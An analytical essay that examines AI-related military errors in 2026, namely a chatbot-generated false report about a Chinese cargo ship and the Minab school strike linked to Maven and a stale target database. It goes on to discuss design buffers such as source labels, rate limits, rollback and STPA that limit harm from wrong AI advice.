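Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 2026) revealed the near-boarding. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) is the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence had originated with the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The table traces the error from there. Its last column lists checks that could have caught the error at each step, and only the final one is known to have worked.

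| Step | What happened | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The chatbot combined the manifest data with other sources and misidentified the cargo | Show which record supports the identification |
| Acceptance | The analyst took the answer as a finding | Compare it with the manifest |
| Formatting | The analyst used AI to produce a standard intelligence report | Label the report as AI-assisted |
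| Circulation | The report spread through the military | Have a second analyst review it |
| Preparation | Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off | Examine the intelligence behind the report |

The operation was loosely coupled in one important respect, because officials had time to investigate with aircraft already in the air and could still call off the boarding with few consequences. A cargo ship making 14 knots takes an hour to cover 14 nautical miles, while Iran Air Flight 655 covered that distance in a little over two minutes.

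Nobody has explained publicly why officials examined the underlying intelligence when they did. The check should work again if a rule requires it before every boarding, but the next false report might get through if officials looked only because someone was suspicious. The military had already begun moving forces before anyone verified the reason for moving them.

The evidence is thinner than the many retellings suggest. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story, in which four sources describe plans to intercept the ship. Only two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false". Ynet attributes the claims about boarding preparations and aircraft to all four. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says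 a special operations analyst discovered the problem, but according to CNN, officials discovered it and the analyst had written the report. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

By Perrow's definition this was a component failure, not a system accident, even leaving aside that nobody came to harm. One wrong answer got unusually far because a series of people passed it on without checking it.

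The model's generality still seems to have helped the error get that far. A narrow program that compared a manifest with a list of controlled goods could also have raised a false alarm, but it would have shown which entry matched. It couldn't have combined the match with signals intelligence or helped write the report. Because one kind of tool did all of this, no specialist had to handle the error along the way.

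Analysts made similar mistakes long before chatbots existed. In 1993 American intelligence concluded that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection found none. The ship case involving a language model therefore shows one way such a model can produce a false alarm, but it does not show that false alarms have become more common.

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Schuler adds that different military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the output. It isn't clear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one.

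### How a school stayed on the target list

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the Minab strike came at around 10:45 on the first morning of the war. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, while Iranian state media put the total at 182. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school directly, along with 12 structures in the adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. The missiles apparently hit their intended targets, and the mistake was in the target list.

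The most detailed account of how it got there is a Bloomberg investigation from September, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarizes it. Together with the satellite images described in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, it gives this history of the site:

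| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the IRGC base stand in one compound |
| 2016–2017 | A fence, walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| December 2025 | An image shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing |
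| February 2026 | The database still lists the site as an IRGC facility, and missiles hit the school |

The 2019 note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

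Before the war, staff loaded the site into Maven with other candidates, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the software. Those people expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Anyone who believed Maven had already checked a record's age had little reason to check it again.

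The military also had few people who might have caught the error. According to Torpey, the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm mitigation staff by roughly 90 percent over several years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one, and no one on any of these teams reviewed the site before the strike. A team of ten would still have had to review 100 targets per person for the opening day.

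Bloomberg's sources also said the pace of the assault left less time for confirmation. But the attackers chose when to start the war, and the school had been separate from the base for about nine years. A planner could have checked the site weeks earlier without slowing the assault on 28 February.

### What remains unpublished or disputed

No public account shows that a language model played any part in choosing the school. Torpey describes overreliance on Maven's artificial intelligence but does not connect any language model to the site. Claude could have summarized the file, ranked it or never processed it. If Maven kept records of its prompts and answers, the Pentagon could use them to find out which.

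Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. That may well be correct contractually, but it doesn't tell us whether users knew what Maven would leave unchecked. If they didn't, each side may have relied on the other to catch errors, as Leveson and colleagues warn.

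Former military officials and sources familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign instead blame humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The former officials who spoke to O'Connor similarly think AI-supported systems mostly performed as programmed, while people may have been unable to keep up. These views are compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a system can perform as programmed and still mislead people about what it checks.

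CNN's reporting is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, which would mean that a system did flag stale data.

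Both accounts could be true if they describe different people. Commanders may have waived the warnings for a large group of targets, while staff further along assumed that any target still on the list had passed a check. The warnings may also have been too common to be much help. Suppose 800 of 1,000 records carry one, including all ten that are wrong. Among the flagged records, the share of wrong ones is

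10 / 800 = 1.25 percent

This is barely higher than the 1 percent among all records. Such a warning wouldn't have helped a commander pick out the school, but re-verifying the site would have, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

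The official investigation may not answer all of this. An investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, but as of early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, according to Cohen. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have been done at the same time. Sources also said Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from interviews, including information that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. High-reliability researchers would expect an organization that keeps lessons from the people who most need them to repeat its mistakes.

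In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". The Defense Department declined to comment on the report, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

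### Minab as a possible system accident

Minab fits the definition of a system accident better than the ship case does. The outdated label, the note left in the wrong database, the mistaken belief about Maven and the depleted review team were separate failures, and each disabled a safeguard against another. Checking the label against current imagery would have made the missing note irrelevant, and Maven's users could have safely trusted the record if the note had been in the right database.

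Perrow excludes disasters caused by large, avoidable mistakes from his category of normal accidents, which counts against placing the Minab strike in it. The deficiencies in the target database had been public for years before the strike. If CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed explicit warnings, the danger was also visible at the time. The UN mission went further and found recklessness, which means that someone was aware of a substantial risk and accepted it, nearly the opposite of being surprised by an unexpected interaction.

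The tight coupling was also largely a choice, which commanders made by demanding so many targets at once. A building doesn't move, and removing one doubtful target from a list of more than 1,000 would hardly have weakened the assault.

On the evidence so far, Minab is best described as an organizational failure with some features of a system accident. That judgment depends heavily on CNN's account of the warnings. If the Pentagon's report shows instead that commanders received no usable warning and that staff had good reason to think Maven checked for old data, Perrow's theory would fit much better. Ding's theory already fits well, since the central flaw was old and known, and remained because replacing the database took too long.

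### The connection that was missing

The failure at Minab came from a missing connection between two conventional systems. The analyst's note existed for about seven years, but it stayed in a tool that didn't communicate with the target database, so the false label there went uncorrected. Much of the worry about language models concerns the opposite problem, connections that let errors spread.

A general-purpose model with access to both might have found the note and compared it with the label. It could also have searched for the site's name and found a school. Some targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times hope for a similar automated check, which would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Unlike a warning about age, a flag for an apparent school would be rare. If it came up for 20 of 1,000 targets, a small staff could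 check them all.

This is a serious objection to treating every new link as a danger. Perrow counts interconnected subsystems without distinguishing links that carry doubts from links that carry only conclusions. Central Command had built links that carried only conclusions, from the target list through Maven to the strike plan, and had none that carried doubts. The waterworks example shows that a risk remains even when doubts are passed on, because a model that has both the label and the evidence against it can explain that evidence away. A model might have read the 2019 note and suggested that the IRGC was using the building as cover.

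More connections also can't help if nobody acts on the information they carry. Commanders who disregarded warnings about old data might also have disregarded a note from 2019.

### What Palantir changed afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions look for anything that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. They have reportedly caught some anomalies.

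This is roughly what some users had wrongly assumed Maven already did. It supplies a missing control and seems likely to prevent some errors of the same kind. But "some anomalies" could be a large or small share of the total. To judge the new functions, the Pentagon would need to know how many faulty records they miss and how many sound ones they flag. It could find out by planting known errors.

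The new functions may also make it more dangerous to believe that Maven catches stale records. Staff who already expected it to do so now have a better reason to rely on it, and research on automation bias suggests that they will check less as a result. A skeptical officer who could previously say that Maven didn't verify its data would now have to know which kinds of errors it checks for. If the only source that contradicts a label is a note in an unconnected tool, the new functions will miss it, as the old software did.

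### Civilian deaths before and after AI

In November 2026 The Intercept published an analysis headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. A rise in deaths is more informative than a single incident because it doesn't depend on which mistakes become public. But several other things changed besides the military's adoption of AI, and any before-and-after comparison has to account for them.

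The largest is the number of strikes. Suppose a force without AI strikes 1,000 targets and 1 percent of them are wrong, and a force with AI strikes 13,000 and halves the error rate to 0.5 percent:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrong targets
13,000 × 0.005 = 65 wrong targets

The second force is more accurate but still hits 55 more wrong targets. Whether AI caused those additional errors depends on how many targets the force would have struck without the software. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If he is right, AI caused part of the increase in tempo, and a study that compared only deaths per strike would not capture that effect.

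Such comparisons are also difficult because the Pentagon cut its civilian harm teams over the same years in which it expanded Maven, so deaths could have risen even if the software had no effect. The type of war matters too, since an air campaign against a state, whose military bases often stand beside homes and schools, differs greatly from the pursuit of small armed groups. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

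If commands adopted Maven at different times, researchers could separate some of these causes by comparing similar kinds of strikes in the same year, with and without the software, and adjusting for the number of staff who reviewed targets. This comparison would not isolate the language model's effect, because Maven used image recognition and other narrow software for years before it had a language model.

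### Why these incidents give no accident rate

An error rate cannot be calculated because neither the number of errors nor the number of uses is public. Dataconomy reported that Maven had more than 20,000 active users at a time when the administration had announced 11,000 targets. In January, before the war began, officials had put the number of users at about 50,000. The two user counts may define a user differently, and neither measures how often people queried the model or acted on its answers.

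The number of errors is just as uncertain. Officials discovered the mistake about the ship because they were about to act on it, and even then it took months to become public. A false report that led to no operation might never have been checked. The school strike drew worldwide attention because so many children died, but a missile that hits an empty warehouse instead of a weapons store doesn't get that scrutiny.

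Suppose *k* errors of a certain kind have become public, the military has used the system *N* times for that kind of work, and a share *r* of the errors becomes public. The error rate is then roughly

*k* / (*N* × *r*)

If the ship is the only public case, *k* = 1. If analysts wrote a million reports with AI and half of all serious errors became public, the serious error rate would be 1 in 500,000 reports. If they wrote 10,000 reports and only 1 percent of serious errors became public, it would be 1 in 100. Both pairs of assumptions are conceivable, and the rates differ by a factor of 5,000. Chance adds further uncertainty because there is only one case.

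Calculating an error rate by dividing one school by 13,000 targets would be no better. It would mean counting every other target as correct, though nobody has published a check of them, and crediting or blaming the language model for strikes in which it may have had no role.

The Pentagon could get a much better estimate of how many targets were wrong, without waiting for another disaster, by drawing 1,000 of the 13,000 at random. Analysts would compare each with imagery from just before the strike, whether or not anyone had complained. If they found no wrong targets, they could be 95 percent confident that the share among all 13,000 was below about 0.3 percent. Maven's records might also show which target files a language model had helped prepare. Comparing those with the rest would be the closest thing yet to a wartime test of general-purpose models against narrow software, though staff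 may have used the model for the harder files, which could bias the comparison.

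## Design choices that put slack between AI advice and military action

Nobody knows how often the models used in the Iran war were wrong, but a headquarters can limit the consequences of a wrong answer without knowing the error rate. There are at least eight ways to build such slack into a decision chain. All of them have drawbacks in war, and any of them can fail.

### No technical path from advice to weapons

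A model with no account on any system that issues orders can't start a strike, however badly it goes wrong. An enemy who plants text in the model's context can't exploit a permission the model doesn't have.

Maven works differently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe how it sends target information and fire orders straight to artillery units once a person approves. They count such links as a benefit because typing the data in again by hand is slow and error-prone. A rough calculation supports them. If a tired operator mistypes one digit in 1,000, the chance of an error in a ten-digit grid reference is

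1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 percent

That would give ten of every 1,000 targets the wrong location, so removing the link entirely could cause as many bad strikes as it prevents. A compromise is to let the model point to a verified record and have ordinary software copy the coordinates from that record to the guns, so that the model never writes a coordinate itself.

The separation fails if operators paste the model's text into orders without reading it, because the manual step then delays orders without checking the advice. It also fails if a forgotten connection still links the systems, as NORAD found in 1979 when test data reached its live display.

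### Fixed formats in place of free text

If a model has to fill in a form, a simple program can check the result. The program can reject a sighting with no source, a strike time that has already passed or a fuel depot in the sea. The form also limits what the next system can receive, as narrow software does.

Armed forces already divide their messages this way. The air tasking order, which schedules a day's flights, has a rigid structure meant for machines, while the accompanying special instructions are often prose for people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect existing software to be good enough for the order and think generative AI would be useful mainly for the prose.

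A fixed format loses whatever its designers left out, such as the flooded road in the artillery example. A free-text note can accompany the message for people to read, as long as no software acts on it. A false entry such as "missile fuel truck" would still pass any check of spelling and range. A form with no "unknown" option can even make things worse, because the model has to give a definite entry when the answer is uncertain.

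### Simple rules that can block an action

A no-strike list records places that forces must not attack. A small program, separate from the model, can compare each proposed target with the list and refuse any match until someone outside the targeting team lifts the block. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a model because it does only one thing. Williams and Yampolskiy give an example from robotics, an AI-controlled helicopter that switches to hovering whenever it flies too low or too fast, even if no one can explain why the AI was flying badly.

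But a rule can fail when its data is outdated or missing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that planners often work from separate copies of the target list and the no-strike list, because classification and poor communications prevent them from sharing one. If someone moves a site to the no-strike list and a planner still has the old copy, the resulting strike can kill civilians or hit friendly forces. In another of their examples, software finds two aircraft and two pilots for a mission with a particular missile, but nobody has entered whether those pilots are qualified to use it. A rule that treats missing data as permission would let the mission go ahead, so the safer default is to block it.

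Blocking strikes means missing some opportunities. An enemy who learns which sites are protected can park launchers beside them, and commanders will want a way to override the block. If overriding takes one click, the block is only a warning, and CNN's sources say commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

### Source labels and a second source

Every claim in a target file could carry a label identifying the original record, its time and the sensor that made it. Software could then count original observations instead of documents. In the waterworks example, the video, the intercept summary and the supply map would have carried a warning that all three depended on one sighting. A rule could require two separate observations before forces move. For fixed targets, commanders could also require the vetting step that The Decoder describes as optional.

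A system can also word its claims so that officers can see what they are based on. Probasco and colleagues contrast a screen that gives "a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that shows how often unrest followed when certain indicators appeared in the past. With the second screen, an officer can ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble the current one.

Intelligence services may resist source labels that expose an agent or a secret sensor, but a code could show that two reports have different origins without identifying those origins. More seriously, some real threats produce only one observation before it is too late to act. Two labels can also look independent when their sources are not, as perhaps happened when two Patriot radars reported the same false missile in 2003.

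### Delays, expiry dates and staged commitment

The US military already has a built-in delay of 72 hours for planning a day of air strikes, a standard timeline that dates from the Vietnam War, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks get frustrated with this delay because he wanted dozens of known targets moved up to the next day or two. Commanders keep a few aircraft on call for surprises, but not enough to strike dozens of targets.

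Delay alone doesn't make a strike safer, because the information behind it goes out of date. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the day of the strikes, so by the time an aircraft arrives, the decision to include a target is between 36 and 60 hours old. A family may have moved into the building since then. A faster process could be safer if the staff used the time saved to check the target again just before the attack.

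Expiry dates force a second look at each site, because its approval lapses unless a person renews it against fresh evidence. A headquarters with 10,000 sites on file and a one-year limit would have to re-examine about 27 a day, which a small team could manage in peacetime. The usual failure is bulk renewal, where one officer extends a thousand entries at once.

Staged commitment means beginning with steps that are easy to reverse. A commander might send a drone to watch a ship and later move a boarding team within range, with separate approval for each step. The other side may still see these preparations and react to them. An officer may also find it harder to call back aircraft already in the air than to refuse them permission to take off.

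### Rate limits and automatic halts

A rate limit caps how many actions a system can propose or approve in a given time. An automatic halt stops those actions when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. The best evidence on both comes from stock markets, because exchanges record every trade.

A program at the futures exchange triggered the five-second pause that ended the flash crash of 2010. It monitored trading for cascades, in which falling prices trigger automatic sales that push prices down further. FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting* explains that the pause lets new buyers submit orders. Selling pressure eased after the pause began at 2:45:28. According to FOW, the fund's selling program kept running until 2:51, into a rising market. So the pause helped break the loop without anyone finding or switching off the program that had fed it.

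FIA adds that after the pause, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading that day while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this made the crash worse.

Since 2012 all American stock exchanges have stopped together for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first threshold was crossed four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

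| Date | Time of halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices closed lower than the level that had triggered the halt, so a pause evidently can't remove the reason for a fall. The exchanges, reviewing their own rules with advisers from trading firms, nevertheless concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the worst-hit shares and the halts helped to stabilize the market overall.

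A common worry about trading halts is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back instead in March 2020. Staff facing an hourly cap on targets might also either rush or hold back.

A headquarters could cap approvals at six per reviewer per hour, which guarantees an average of ten minutes each. It could also halt all new targets when a check finds, say, three contradicted files in an hour. The halt has to cover every unit that acts on the list, or the artillery may keep firing from an old copy. People also need to agree on how to restart. When the exchanges prepared a test of the full-day halt in 2019, they found they had different plans for reopening the next morning.

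Unlike a market halt, which binds buyers and sellers alike, a military halt does not stop the enemy from moving. An enemy who knew the threshold could plant contradictions to trigger a halt before an attack. These risks are a good reason to let planned strikes halt automatically but exempt the systems that defend the force.

### Pinned versions, trial running and rollback

Pinning a version means freezing the model together with its standing instructions, filters and search software, so nothing changes without a decision. In a trial run, the new version receives the same questions as the old one, but its answers go only to testers. Rollback requires keeping the old version installed and ready.

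Suppose a headquarters asks 1,000 questions a day and runs both versions for two weeks. If the answers differ in substance on 3 percent of the 14,000 questions, testers have 420 pairs of answers to read. At five minutes each, that takes 35 hours. The questions come from actual work, but the trial can't show how staff would react to the new answers.

This conflicts with the Pentagon's aim of delivering new models within 30 days. It requires extra computers, and a headquarters may be stuck for two more weeks with a fault that the new version has fixed, as the crew at Dhahran was stuck with old clock software. If the new version wrote false labels into a shared database, the old version will still read them after a rollback. Each entry therefore needs a tag identifying the version that wrote it, so that staff can withdraw a bad version's entries when they withdraw the version.

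### A practised manual fallback

Switching off a faulty model is safe only if the work can go on without it. Williams and Yampolskiy rate a system as highly correctable when people can turn the AI off without disrupting everything else, or when a backup can take over quickly.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect capable software to tempt leaders to cut staff and time too far, which would leave armed forces less able to cope if it broke down. They celebrate figures suggesting that twenty people with Maven do the work of two thousand. If so, twenty people without it can do about 1 percent of that work, and a headquarters that handled 1,000 targets a day would handle ten. A realistic fallback therefore needs a short list of essential tasks, chosen beforehand, and people who know how to do them.

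Training without the model one day a month takes about 5 percent of working days. Some of these drills have to be unannounced, because a staff that knows the date can print out the model's summaries the night before.

### Whether more checks make a system safer

It seems natural to respond to unreliable advice by adding another checker. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss the same one

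0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent

of the time. But if the second checker misses 60 percent of the errors that got past the first, the figure is

0.10 × 0.60 = 6 percent

The second checker still helps, but it cuts the share of errors missed from 10 percent to 6, rather than to 1. It also adds false alarms. If each checker independently stops 5 percent of sound files, together they stop nearly 10 percent, and people under pressure learn to approve stopped files without reviewing them properly.

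Perrow objects that a safeguard is also a component, which can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966 the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted after metal plates that its builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. Sagan found a similar problem with the bomber that crashed near Thule. It had been circling there as a backup, so that its crew could report whether the base's missile-warning radar still existed if communications failed. If one of its bombs had exploded in the crash, the explosion could have looked like the Soviet attack that the bomber was there to rule out.

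Sagan adds two arguments about people. Someone who knows that another person will check the work may take less care, and leaders who feel protected may take greater risks. The numbers show how much the first effect can matter. If the first checker relaxes and misses 20 percent of errors instead of 10, and the second still misses 60 percent of those, then

0.20 × 0.60 = 12 percent

get through. Two checkers would then do worse than one careful checker alone.

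Independent backups can catch errors, as in 1979, when satellites and radars that worked on different principles exposed NORAD's false alarm within minutes. Sagan's argument against redundancy applies most to backups that share sources, staff or assumptions with what they check, and least to a simple device that uses different evidence and can only stop an action. Such a device adds one new interaction, an unwanted stop, which matters little for a planned strike but a great deal for air defence.

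### AI that checks AI

Using one model to check another is the cheapest form of redundancy and probably the least independent. The experiments on shared errors found that capable models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. Both models may also receive the same false label or planted text.

A designer can make the second model more independent by changing its inputs and its task. It could receive the original video without the first model's summary, and describe the vehicle. It could search only for evidence against striking the target. It should have the power to hold a file but never to release one, so that its errors delay strikes rather than start them. A plain lookup in the list of protected sites would still catch some errors that both models miss.

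When a second model checks the first, someone also has to decide what happens if they disagree. Williams and Yampolskiy recall that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which left the operators more confused. They argue that an AI that reports only that something has malfunctioned is easier to deal with than one that gives a misleading explanation. A checking model that flags a file and opens the conflicting record would suit a busy officer better than one that writes a page of argument. The second model's value depends on how many errors it catches that the first one missed.

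### One unsafe order, analysed with STPA

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such weaknesses before an accident. It begins with the losses people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. Analysts diagram who controls what and what information each controller gets back. They then examine every command for four ways it could be unsafe.

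In deciding whether to order the boarding of a foreign cargo ship, for example, the losses to prevent are deaths, a clash with the country that owns the ship, and the delivery of weapons parts if the ship is carrying them.

| How the order can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | The cargo is harmless |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The ship does carry weapons parts and reaches port |
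| It comes too early or too late | The team boards before a second source has reported |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The order stands after analysts withdraw the report behind it |

For each row, analysts ask how a competent person could end up in that situation. A commander might order a boarding because the report looks like confirmed intelligence, even though the chatbot, the formatting tool and the message system all worked as built. The report therefore needs to show which claims come from a model. For the last row, analysts ask whether the withdrawal of a report would reach the boarding team, and how long it would take. A diagram that followed only the report upwards would omit this path. The headquarters would need a recall message that goes to everyone who received the original, and a test of how fast it arrives.

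System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits general-purpose models better than methods that start from components. Nobody can list everything a language model might output, but a headquarters issues few kinds of dangerous order, so analysts can start from those. Leveson reports that when two analysts applied STPA to the American missile defence system, they found so many routes to an accidental launch that fixing them delayed testing and deployment by about six months. She invented the method, so more comparisons by outsiders would be useful. STPA also gives no probabilities, and it can miss a scenario that none of the analysts imagines.

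### From chatbot report to boarding order

The 2026 ship incident shows where several of these buffers would go. In its simplest form, the chain without them is:

chatbot answer → formatted report → commanders → aircraft take off → boarding

With buffers, it becomes:

chatbot answer → **source labels** → report marked "one source, AI-assisted" → **second source** → commanders → **order to follow the ship, expiring in six hours** → aircraft take off → **fresh approval** → boarding

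The labels would show the manifest's words next to the chatbot's reading of them, so the analyst could easily compare the two. If the report still went up, commanders could order surveillance based on a single source, but not a boarding. The expiry time would stop surveillance from turning into a boarding merely because nobody had cancelled it. Whoever gave fresh approval would have to open the original record, and the recall message from the STPA example would go back along the whole chain.

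If the second source takes two hours and the fresh approval another thirty minutes, a ship making 14 knots travels 35 nautical miles during the delay. If its port is 200 nautical miles away, the commander still has more than 11 hours before it arrives. In the real case, officials examined the report before any boarding and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive. The buffers would move that examination to before aircraft took off and require it even if nobody was suspicious.

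The labels and the second-source check could still fail together. If the second source were another agency's summary of the same chatbot report, the check would depend on the labels to reveal that, and they could do so only if both agencies used them.

### Where slack is unaffordable

An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. That rules out a two-hour wait for a second source, and even a ten-second pause uses a tenth of the time available. Acting without a pause is also dangerous. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how, in December 2024, the cruiser fired at two American jets between 11:25 and 11:26 at night, hitting one and missing the other, and targeted a third but didn't fire. The first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal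 officer in the strike group, who noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others had treated as a missile. A forced pause after the first shot might have spared the second crew the danger, but it could have sunk the ship if the contacts had been missiles.

For such systems, designers have to build in the slack earlier. Crews can test identification codes before aircraft take off, agree on safe return routes, and publish the times when friendly jets are due. Narrow software can compare a contact with those routes in a fraction of a second. A general-purpose model could help prepare the plan the day before, when people have time to check it, and have no role in the firing decision.

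Delay also leads to deaths in slower situations. Soldiers under fire may die while a headquarters waits for a second source, and a launcher that gets away may later be used to kill people. Probasco and colleagues cite the rule, made famous by General Colin Powell, that a commander should decide with 40 to 70 percent of the information, because waiting for more often means acting too late.

A simple comparison shows when a check is worth its delay. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the error, and *H* the number of deaths the error would cause. If the advice is right, each minute of delay costs *c* lives, and the check takes *t* minutes. The check saves lives on average if

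*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *t*

If an AI recommendation has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and a mistake would kill 100 people, the check saves 0.8 lives on average. If the target is an empty-looking depot that threatens nobody today, waiting loses close to zero lives and the check is clearly worth it. If the target is a mortar that kills one soldier every ten minutes, a ten-minute check loses 0.99 lives on average, because the recommendation is right 99 percent of the time. That is slightly more than the check saves. With a 2 percent chance of error, the check would save more lives than it loses. Nobody has measured the error rate of these models in war, so commanders will have to set different delays for different kinds of target and revise them as evidence comes in.

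### What published recommendations ask for

Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Commanders should decide when, where and for what a system may operate, and be able to withdraw it as conditions change, much as they already adjust permission to use weapons.
- Operators should train and qualify, with examinations for those involved in lethal decisions.
- Units should prove repeatedly, from logged performance data, that they can use the system well.
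- Each unit should have an AI safety officer.
- Units should record incidents and publish some of them, partly so that a rival doesn't mistake a malfunction for an attack.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* gives a later version of the list and calls the safety officer a Responsible AI Officer. Probasco and colleagues point out that all five items concern people rather than technology. Skilled operators are necessary, but a highly qualified officer with 86 seconds per target still can't open the original records. The recommendation that use be reversible is the closest to the design choices above, and it requires both rollback and a manual fallback.

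Assaad and Williams propose more oversight from outside the unit. They want trained experts to review a system's safety before it enters use, with the option of rejecting it, and to name in advance the events that would trigger another review. A new model version would be an obvious trigger. The review would cover security, trust and liability as well as technical faults. They also ask for written descriptions of what the people and the software are each responsible for, which might have exposed the mistaken belief that Maven checked for stale records. Finally, they suggest that states consider an independent regulator, perhaps modelled on nuclear regulators. It would need access to secret systems, and armed forces would probably resist letting it halt their use in wartime.

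Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco come closest to a technical design. They reject one large agent that does everything and instead give language models narrow roles, such as preparing versions of documents that are safe to share with allies. For matching aircraft to targets, they prefer scheduling algorithms like those parcel companies use. Narrow roles would sacrifice some of the breadth that might have connected the 2019 note about the Minab school with the target list, but a separate model could still search for such contradictions without any power to act on them.

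American policy currently requires few of these eight buffers for advisory software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, read Directive 3000.09 as not covering such software at all. If they are right, a headquarters could connect a general-purpose model to its target files without any of the buffers and still comply with the directive.
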